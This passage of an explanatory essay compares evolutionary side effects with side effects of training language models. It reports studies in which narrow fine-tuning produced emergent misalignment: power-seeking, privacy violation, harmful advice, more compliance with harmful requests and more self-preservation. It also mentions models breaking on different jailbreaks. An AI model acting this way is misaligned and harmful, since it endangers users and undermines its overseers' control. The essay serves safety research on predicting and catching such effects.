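Misalignment also takes different forms depending on the training data, which fits the general-tendency explanation because a by-product should vary with its cause. Domingues and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations.

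Later training can remove some side effects. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving badly. Its behaviour got worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model was trained in reasoning.

### Differences between training runs

Researchers can use repeated training runs, like Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria, to tell by-products from traits that arise by chance, because by-products should recur across runs. The closest counterpart to chance fixation is a set of networks that do equally well on the training measure but behave differently elsewhere.

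In a 2020 study, Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned a language model called BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. The training data rarely contained such pairs, so the rule a copy learned hardly affected its training score.

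In the same year, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in medical imaging and several other fields, and called it underspecification. For example, networks that detected eye disease equally well in ordinary tests differed in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data.

More recent work suggests that chance has less influence on some traits than on others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models with different seeds give to the next word. The models' predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. Models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. Chance seems to matter most where the training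 data gives the least guidance, much as genetic drift matters most where selection is weak.

The direction of a side effect can be predictable even when its size varies with the random seed used in training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each of several models on the same data with different seeds, then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case. In the most variable case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

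In a study of emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues looked for training runs that learned the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate changed during training, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training error and better behaviour than the other. The largest difference in behaviour within these pairs shrank as they tested the models on more questions, so much of it was probably measurement noise. In these experiments, misbehaviour depended mainly on how well the model had learned the training data. This suggests that the broad misbehaviour is a by-product of learning the narrow task, although changing the learning rate explores only some of the ways in which runs can differ.

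The stage of training that produces the differences matters because developers often fine-tune one base model many times, so a quirk in the base model can reach every fine-tuned version. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier studies of BERT found that changing the seed in fine-tuning changed more of a model's answers than changing the seed in the original training. But for human-like reasoning biases, the base model mattered more than the examples used to fine-tune it. Fixing every seed doesn't remove all chance, because some calculations on graphics chips give slightly different results each time, and training can amplify the difference.

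*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several random seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Training a leading model from scratch costs far more, so developers seldom repeat it just to see what changes. For most habits of the largest models, such as often mentioning goblins, nobody knows whether a second run would produce them.

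## How far side effects can be predicted

Whether side effects are predictable depends on what someone wants to know about them. It helps to separate four questions:

1. Will there be any side effects?
2. Which traits will change?
3. In which direction will they change, and by how much?
4. What will a long run produce?

It is usually easy to predict that selection will have some side effect. Genes and network parameters tend to affect several things at once, so strong selection on one trait will almost certainly change others. A breeder in 1950 could have been confident that selecting cows for milk would change something besides milk, but would have needed measurements to predict that fertility would fall and by how much.

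### Forecasts from genetic variation

For the second and third questions, biologists use the G matrix, a table of genetic variances and covariances. To make a forecast, they also need to know how strongly selection acts on each trait. Nobody knows how strong past selection was in the wild, so researchers often test the weaker prediction that traits with more heritable variation should differ more between populations.

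In *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations*, Opedal, Armbruster and colleagues (2022) tested whether a trait's evolvability predicts how much it differs between populations of flowering plants. They defined evolvability as the trait's heritable variance divided by the square of its average. If petal length averages 20 mm and has a heritable variance of 0.8 mm², its evolvability is 0.8/400, or 0.2%. Across 26 species, a trait with 10% more evolvability differed about 9.8% more between populations, measured as the variance of the logarithms of the population averages.

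Evolvability and trait function, together with the number of populations in each study and the distance between them, explained about 40% of the variation in how far traits had diverged. Knowing whether a trait belonged to a flower or to the rest of the plant added only about two percentage points, although leaves and stems had diverged more than flowers.

Opedal and colleagues also looked at combinations of traits, such as larger leaves together with fewer flowers. About 81% of populations had diverged in a combination with above-average evolvability. If genetic variation did not affect divergence, the expected figure would be roughly half.

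Drift could produce the same pattern, because a trait with more heritable variation also drifts further. Under drift alone, the variance between populations after t generations is 2Vt, where V is the heritable variance that mutation adds each generation. The heritable variance within a population settles at 2VNe, where Ne is the effective population size, so the ratio of the two is t/Ne. In the plant data this ratio was close to 1, so drift alone would require the populations to have been separate for about Ne generations. Opedal and colleagues think many of the populations are too small for this to be plausible. They favour an explanation in which weak selection pulls each population towards a moving optimum.

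Under either explanation, a botanist could use evolvability to predict which traits will differ most between populations. She could not use it to predict whether the flowers on a particular mountain will be larger or smaller than average, because that depends on what selection favours there. The study also compares present variation with past divergence, so it isn't strictly a forecast. The G matrix may have come to match the divergence, for example because selection shaped both.

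Some forecasts have succeeded when tested in experiments. In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a G matrix from unselected *Brassica rapa* plants correctly predicted the direction of change in most cases. Walter and McGuigan (2023), in *Predicting the future*, describe an experiment by Mallard and colleagues in which the G matrix accurately predicted how a worm species would adapt to a new environment over multiple generations.

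Other forecasts have failed. *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies* notes that in most studies, the observed response to selection has differed from the one predicted from a single trait's heritability. One likely reason is that the trait's genetic links with other traits help or hinder the response. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* concerns an experiment in which body size responded to selection in only one direction, although the breeder's equation implies that a trait should respond in either.

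### Why the forecasts get worse with time

The G matrix describes a population at one time, and selection changes the matrix. In the *Brassica* experiment, selection for taller plants used up much of the genetic variance in height. A G matrix measured in the tall plants afterwards would have badly underestimated how much height and floral scent could respond to selection.

A covariance can even change sign. *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance* reports an experiment on white campion. At the start, males with genes for more flowers also tended to have genes for a larger leaf area per gram of leaf, with a genetic correlation of 0.64. After four generations of selection against this combination, the correlation was −0.96 in one selected line and 0.47 in the other, compared with 0.52 in an unselected line. These estimates are imprecise, but the correlations in the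 two selected lines appear to have ended up with opposite signs. Someone who used the original correlation to predict how further selection on one trait would change the other would have got the direction wrong in the first line and right in the second.

Side effects seem more predictable over long periods. Goswami and colleagues note that single mutations can markedly alter how skull measurements vary together in laboratory mice, yet that the pattern is broadly similar across most mammals. Strong selection can still break up such patterns. In most placental mammals, for instance, the forelimbs and hind limbs vary together, but this link is weaker in species that fly, swing through trees or walk on two legs.

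Even a constant G matrix would not be enough to predict where a population ends up. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* combines a typical evolvability of 0.1% with a typical selection strength of 0.9. With these values, a trait grows by 0.09% per generation and doubles in about 770 generations. Ordinary genetic variation therefore allows very large changes over tens of thousands of generations. The outcome depends mainly on what selection favours during that time, so predicting it largely means predicting future conditions.

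### Whether evolution repeats itself

Another way to approach the fourth question is to run evolution more than once. Gould thought that if we could replay the history of life, it would turn out radically different each time. The paper *Evolution* argues the opposite, citing features that evolved more than once, such as the rotating flagella that both bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) use to swim.

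Experiments suggest that some changes repeat much more reliably than others, and pleiotropy seems to be part of the reason. In *Pleiotropy increases parallel selection signatures during adaptation from standing genetic variation*, Lai, Hsu and colleagues (2025) analysed ten populations of fruit flies that came from the same founders and had evolved in a hot laboratory for more than 100 generations. They picked 1,775 genes whose activity had changed in the same direction in at least three populations, and measured how consistent each change was across all ten.

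Genes that are active in many tissues probably affect many traits (a property called pleiotropy), and these genes changed more consistently. The rank correlation between how widely a gene is active and how consistently it changed was 0.26. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.) With a second measure of pleiotropy, based on how many other genes a gene interacts with, the correlation was only 0.11.

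One explanation is that selection has long removed variants of pleiotropic genes, because changing them disturbs many traits. The flies started with less variation in these genes, so different populations had fewer ways to adapt and more often adapted in the same way. Lai and colleagues found support for this with both measures of pleiotropy. They also found a direct effect of pleiotropy, but only with the measure based on tissues. This effect may have arisen because a change in one of these genes improved several useful traits at once. The genes that had not responded were even more pleiotropic, so very high pleiotropy may prevent change.

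These correlations are weak, but they suggest that pleiotropy does not necessarily make evolution unpredictable. A gene with many effects produces more side effects, but those side effects may be somewhat more likely to recur in other populations.

### The bacteria that learned to use citrate

The best-known replay experiment comes from Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*. Their medium has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that one population evolved the ability to use it after 15 years and was still the only one after 30.

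At the bacteria's normal mutation rate, each population had probably produced every possible change to a single DNA letter many times by then, so waiting for a single ordinary mutation does not explain the delay. Citrate use needed either an extremely rare kind of mutation or a more ordinary one in a cell that already had certain other mutations.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008. They revived frozen bacteria from different stages of the successful population's history and let them evolve again. If the delay was due only to a very rare mutation, early and late samples should have had the same small chance of success. If earlier mutations mattered, late samples should have done better, and they did. None of more than eight trillion cells descended from the original ancestor evolved the ability to use citrate. The successful population seems to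 have acquired the necessary genetic background by about 20,000 generations, long before any of its members could use citrate.

Using citrate is an adaptation, since it gave the bacteria a large supply of food, but the *potential* to evolve that ability was an unselected trait. The earlier mutations can't have spread because they helped the bacteria use citrate, since that ability did not yet exist. Comparing how well the twelve populations grew on glucose would have given no reason to single out the one that later used citrate.

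Timing mattered too. The title of Leon and colleagues' paper says that the innovation depended on "maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides". A cell that could use citrate slightly would presumably have lost out early on, when other lineages were still greatly improving their growth on glucose.

Biologists use the term "historical contingency" for this kind of dependence on the past. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that it arises when a mutation helps only in the presence of certain others, because later evolution then depends on which mutations the population happened to get. If every mutation had the same effect whatever came before, the order of mutations would not matter.

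The word "contingency" can mislead, though. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* points out that people use it both for an unlikely event and for one that is quite likely once something else has happened. Citrate use was very unlikely as judged in 1988, but much less so for someone who had a sample from generation 25,000 and knew the results of the replays.

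How repeatable evolution looks also depends on whether one tries to predict mutations or traits. The title of *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* describes one possible result, in which the viruses' past affected their genetic changes but not their final traits. In such a case, it can be possible to predict traits without being able to predict the mutations behind them.

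### Measuring spillover between 24 tendencies

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the second and third questions for language models. It compares several ways of forecasting "spillover", its term for a change in one tendency caused by training or prompting for another.

They chose 24 tendencies, including cooperation, spitefulness, power-seeking, risk-taking and claiming to be sentient. For each, they wrote 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, and tried to remove questions that also brought out other tendencies. They tried to raise one tendency at a time in one of three models with openly available parameters. Two were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, before and after its maker trained it to be an assistant. The third, Nemotron-3-Super, has 120 billion parameters.

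They used four methods:

- a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, with the score for the tendency as the reward

Another language model scored the answers for every tendency from 0 to 100. To stop changes near the ends of this scale from looking too small, Hunter and colleagues converted each score s into a logit:

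logit = ln(q / (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) / 101

A rise from 20 to 30 adds about 0.53 to the logit, and a rise from 1 to 11 adds about 2.14. The spillover from tendency A to tendency B is then:

S(A → B) = (average logit of B after raising A − average logit of B before) / σ_B

Here σ_B is the standard deviation of the logits for B across individual test questions, in the original model and all the versions made with the same method.

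On the first question, Hunter and colleagues found that training clearly changed tendencies other than its target. In a typical run among the 237 that successfully changed their target, the other tendencies changed by an average of 0.27 times as much as the target, ignoring direction. If training raised its target by 2 units, the others moved up or down by about half a unit on average. Runs that changed their target more also tended to have more spillover.

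### Which forecasts worked

The following table shows how well different forecasts ranked the spillover from fine-tuning, with one entry for each model and each pair of tendencies:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the observed spillover |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other two models on the same examples | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of the same model's other fine-tuning runs | 0.58 |
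| GRPO on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | About 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in human psychology | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

Small differences in the table mean little, partly because not every forecast covered all three models. But forecasts based on experiments on other models did clearly better than forecasts based on reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading Anthropic model, could read the definitions and test questions but saw no results. Hunter and colleagues gave it various theories of how models generalise, but none clearly improved on its own judgement. With one of the best-scoring theories, it predicted the right direction 64% of the time, and the models' predictions about themselves were right 60% of the time, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

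Even with a rank correlation of 0.71, the forecast can miss many of the largest increases. Suppose a developer uses it to list the 10% of pairs where a tendency is predicted to rise most. If forecasts and results both follow bell curves, this list will contain about half of the pairs actually in the top 10%. With a correlation of 0.35 it will contain about a quarter, and a random list would contain 10%.

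The forecasts from human psychology failed. In people, honesty and humility go with low narcissism. Training the models to be honest and humble lowered their narcissism by 0.59, but training them to be narcissistic left their honesty and humility almost unchanged. According to the forecast, training in cooperation should also have made models kinder, but it lowered both their agreeableness and their concern for the user by 0.52.

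### "Drift" towards the base model

Hunter and colleagues use "drift" to mean the average change in a tendency across all the runs that targeted other tendencies. Unlike genetic drift, which has no preferred direction, this change is systematic. Whatever they tried to teach Qwen3.5-9B by fine-tuning, it tended to claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less concern for the user.

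Most of this movement was towards the base model, the version before assistant training. Across the 24 tendencies, the average change had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. Part of that correlation could arise because any disturbance pushes extreme scores towards the middle of the scale, but it was still 0.72 after Hunter and colleagues allowed for this. This fits the earlier suggestion that fine-tuning lets tendencies left over from the base model return.

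This systematic change predicts spillover as well as system prompts do, without any information about which tendency a run targeted. So a good part of what makes spillover predictable is that some tendencies change easily in a given model. This may also account for some of the 0.71, if the same tendencies change easily in different models. Testing that would require subtracting each model's average change before comparing the models.

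### When harmless training raised unwanted tendencies

Some training towards harmless or admirable tendencies raised worrying ones in all three models:

| Fine-tuned to show more | Tendency that rose | Average spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of sentience | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
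| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

The sentience result is large but not very mysterious, since in human writing nearly everything that claims to have feelings also wants to stay alive. The link between cooperation and compliance with harmful requests also makes sense in hindsight, because helping with a harmful request is a way of cooperating with the user. But in Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other tendencies raised this compliance by 0.56 on average, so a large part of the 0.84 rise after training on cooperation may be a general effect of fine-tuning. Spitefulness after training in virtue ethics is harder to explain, and few people would have predicted it.

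The study has other limits. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of tendency, method and model only once, so nobody can tell how close the best forecast comes to the best possible one. If two runs on the same model with different random seeds agreed at only 0.75, a forecast that scored 0.71 would be close to the best possible, but if they agreed at 0.95, a lot would remain unexplained. One language model scored all the answers. A second model agreed with it closely, but people made only spot checks.

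Some of the spillover may come from other features of the training examples, since an answer written to show spite also has a certain tone, length and way of reasoning. In a side experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on neutral answers written by three other models. Its unrelated tendencies closely matched those of one writer (a correlation of 0.90), matched those of another less closely (0.71), and matched those of the third no better than chance. This also helps explain why the other two models, which had learned from the same examples, gave the best forecasts.

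### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

Running the training on another model takes a lot of compute. Two other studies from 2026 tried to predict side effects from the original model's internal activity, before any training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied where emergent misalignment appears. They averaged the original model's internal activity on the harmful training examples to find the centre of the training data, then measured how far each of 822 questions from real chatbot conversations was from that centre. After fine-tuning, the closer a question was to the centre, the more harmful the model's answers tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the pattern is not simply due to questions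 near the centre already getting more harmful answers.

The figure of −0.73 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise in single answers. For each combination, they also reported the result from the best-performing layer of the network, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

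How much training data differs from ordinary questions helps explain why some data leads to more misaligned answers than other data. Bad advice looks more like ordinary questions than code does, and formatting the same content as code instead of advice cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

But distance was almost useless for predicting the effect of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues paraphrased a question or added a few random characters or words to the end, the harmfulness of the answers could change a lot. A more detailed measure predicted these changes better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. However, the researchers had to fit it to the answers of a model that was already misaligned, so it can predict that model's answers to new questions but not the result of a new training run.

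Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked more broadly which other values change when a model is trained on one value. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how its models should behave. They trained four models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and tested each trained model on all 66 in situations where two values conflict. For each value, they measured how much of the gap between the model's original rate of acting on it and 100% was closed by training. A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, scores 0.5.

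The best forecasts came from comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value. If two values produced similar activity, training on one tended to strengthen the other, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05. Values with similar descriptions can therefore be largely unrelated inside the model, so a list of intended values may be a poor guide to side effects.

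The same measure was somewhat predictive when models were trained on several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model on each of 64 sets of six values. When the values in a set had similar internal activity, the model kept to those values better after someone inserted a contrary answer into the conversation (correlation 0.43).

In one of these studies, distance from the training data indicates where a known side effect will show up. In the other, the similarity of internal activity gives some idea of which values will change. Neither measure predicts what will happen after many further stages of training.

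### How far spillover resembles the G matrix

A table of spillovers looks a lot like a G matrix. Both have a row and a column for every trait, and in both a few combinations of traits account for much of the variation. Hunter and colleagues found that three groups of tendencies account for about half of the variation between their altered models, and that the same groups appear in all three models. One group contains narcissism, claims of superintelligence and risk-taking. Plant populations likewise tend to diverge in the few combinations of traits with the most heritable variation.

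The analogy fails in four ways, the first of which is symmetry. A G matrix is always symmetrical, because the covariance of milk yield with fertility equals the covariance of fertility with milk yield. The equation given earlier for small steps of gradient descent also implies symmetry. If spillover were symmetrical, developers could train a copy of a model to seek power, see which harmless tendencies changed, and then know which kinds of harmless training to be careful with.

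In Hunter and colleagues' data, the spillover from B to A predicted the spillover from A to B fairly well for GRPO (0.56) but poorly for fine-tuning on examples (0.18). This may be because GRPO rewards the target tendency itself, as the equation assumes, while fine-tuning on examples trains the model on everything in the answers. The difference could also arise if almost any fine-tuning increases compliance with harmful requests. Training on cooperation would then increase compliance, but training on compliance would not necessarily increase cooperation.

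Liu and colleagues' data suggest more symmetry. For each of their tables, they report the correlation with a symmetrical version of itself. If r is the correlation between mirror-image entries, this figure should be about √((1 + r)/2). It was about 0.87 for fine-tuning on examples, so r is roughly 0.5, and about 0.90 for a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so r is roughly 0.6. Both studies found less symmetry when models learned from examples, though the gap is much smaller in Liu and colleagues' data.

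Another difference is that a G matrix comes from measurements made before selection, whereas a spillover table lists what happened after training, like a breeder's record of past responses. The closest counterpart to G in a model is a measurement made before training, such as the similarity of internal activity, and that predicts less well.

The training method also matters more than the comparison with breeding implies. In the breeder's equation, G is a property of the population, so a breeder can use the same matrix for any combination of selected traits. In these models, fine-tuning and GRPO had quite different side effects even when they trained for the same tendency.

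The breeder's equation adds up the effects of selecting on several traits, as in the earlier example of mice selected for both weight and leanness. Hunter and colleagues raised only one tendency at a time, so their table does not show whether side effects add up the same way. A developer who wants to cancel the side effects of training a model to cooperate by also training it to refuse would have to test the combination.

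### What pilot runs can reveal

Given these results, the best way to predict the side effects of a large training run is to do a smaller one first. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model on the data intended for the large one and test it for many tendencies, including some that seem unrelated to the training. A second small run on neutral examples would show which changes come from fine-tuning in general. If even that is too expensive, the developer can use system prompts instead, which require no training.

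Repeating a pilot with several random seeds is worth the extra compute, because a side effect that appears every time will probably appear in the large run too. If a side effect appears in three pilots out of ten, the developer learns that chance plays a part, but not whether the large run will have it.

Pilots also miss side effects, and the size of the model can matter. In the replication of emergent misalignment with insecure code, for instance, a pilot on a small model could easily have suggested that the data was safe. Hunter and colleagues found that their models agreed fairly well with one another despite a thirteenfold difference in size, but they did not test whether this holds for the largest models.

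A pilot can also miss rare behaviour. Hunter and colleagues used 3,683 test questions in all. If a side effect appears in one answer out of 10,000, a test of that size has only about a 31% chance of revealing it. Yet in a model that gives ten million answers a day, the side effect would appear about a thousand times a day. A pilot also reveals nothing about tendencies that nobody thinks to measure; for example, OpenAI would not have found the goblins with a test for power-seeking.

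Long-run effects are the hardest to predict from a pilot. Someone who watched twelve pilot populations of *E. coli* for ten years would have seen no sign that one of them would later evolve the ability to live on citrate. Similarly, an early stage of training could leave a model with an unnoticed potential that only a later stage brings out, and a short pilot of either stage alone would look harmless.

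Like Lenski's group, developers can save copies along the way. They can measure spillover again at each stage instead of relying on the first estimate, just as a breeder should re-estimate G after strong selection. If a bad tendency appears, they can repeat the training from several earlier copies, using new random seeds for each. If the tendency returns only from the later copies, something that happened before those copies were saved made it likely, and developers can look for the cause there.
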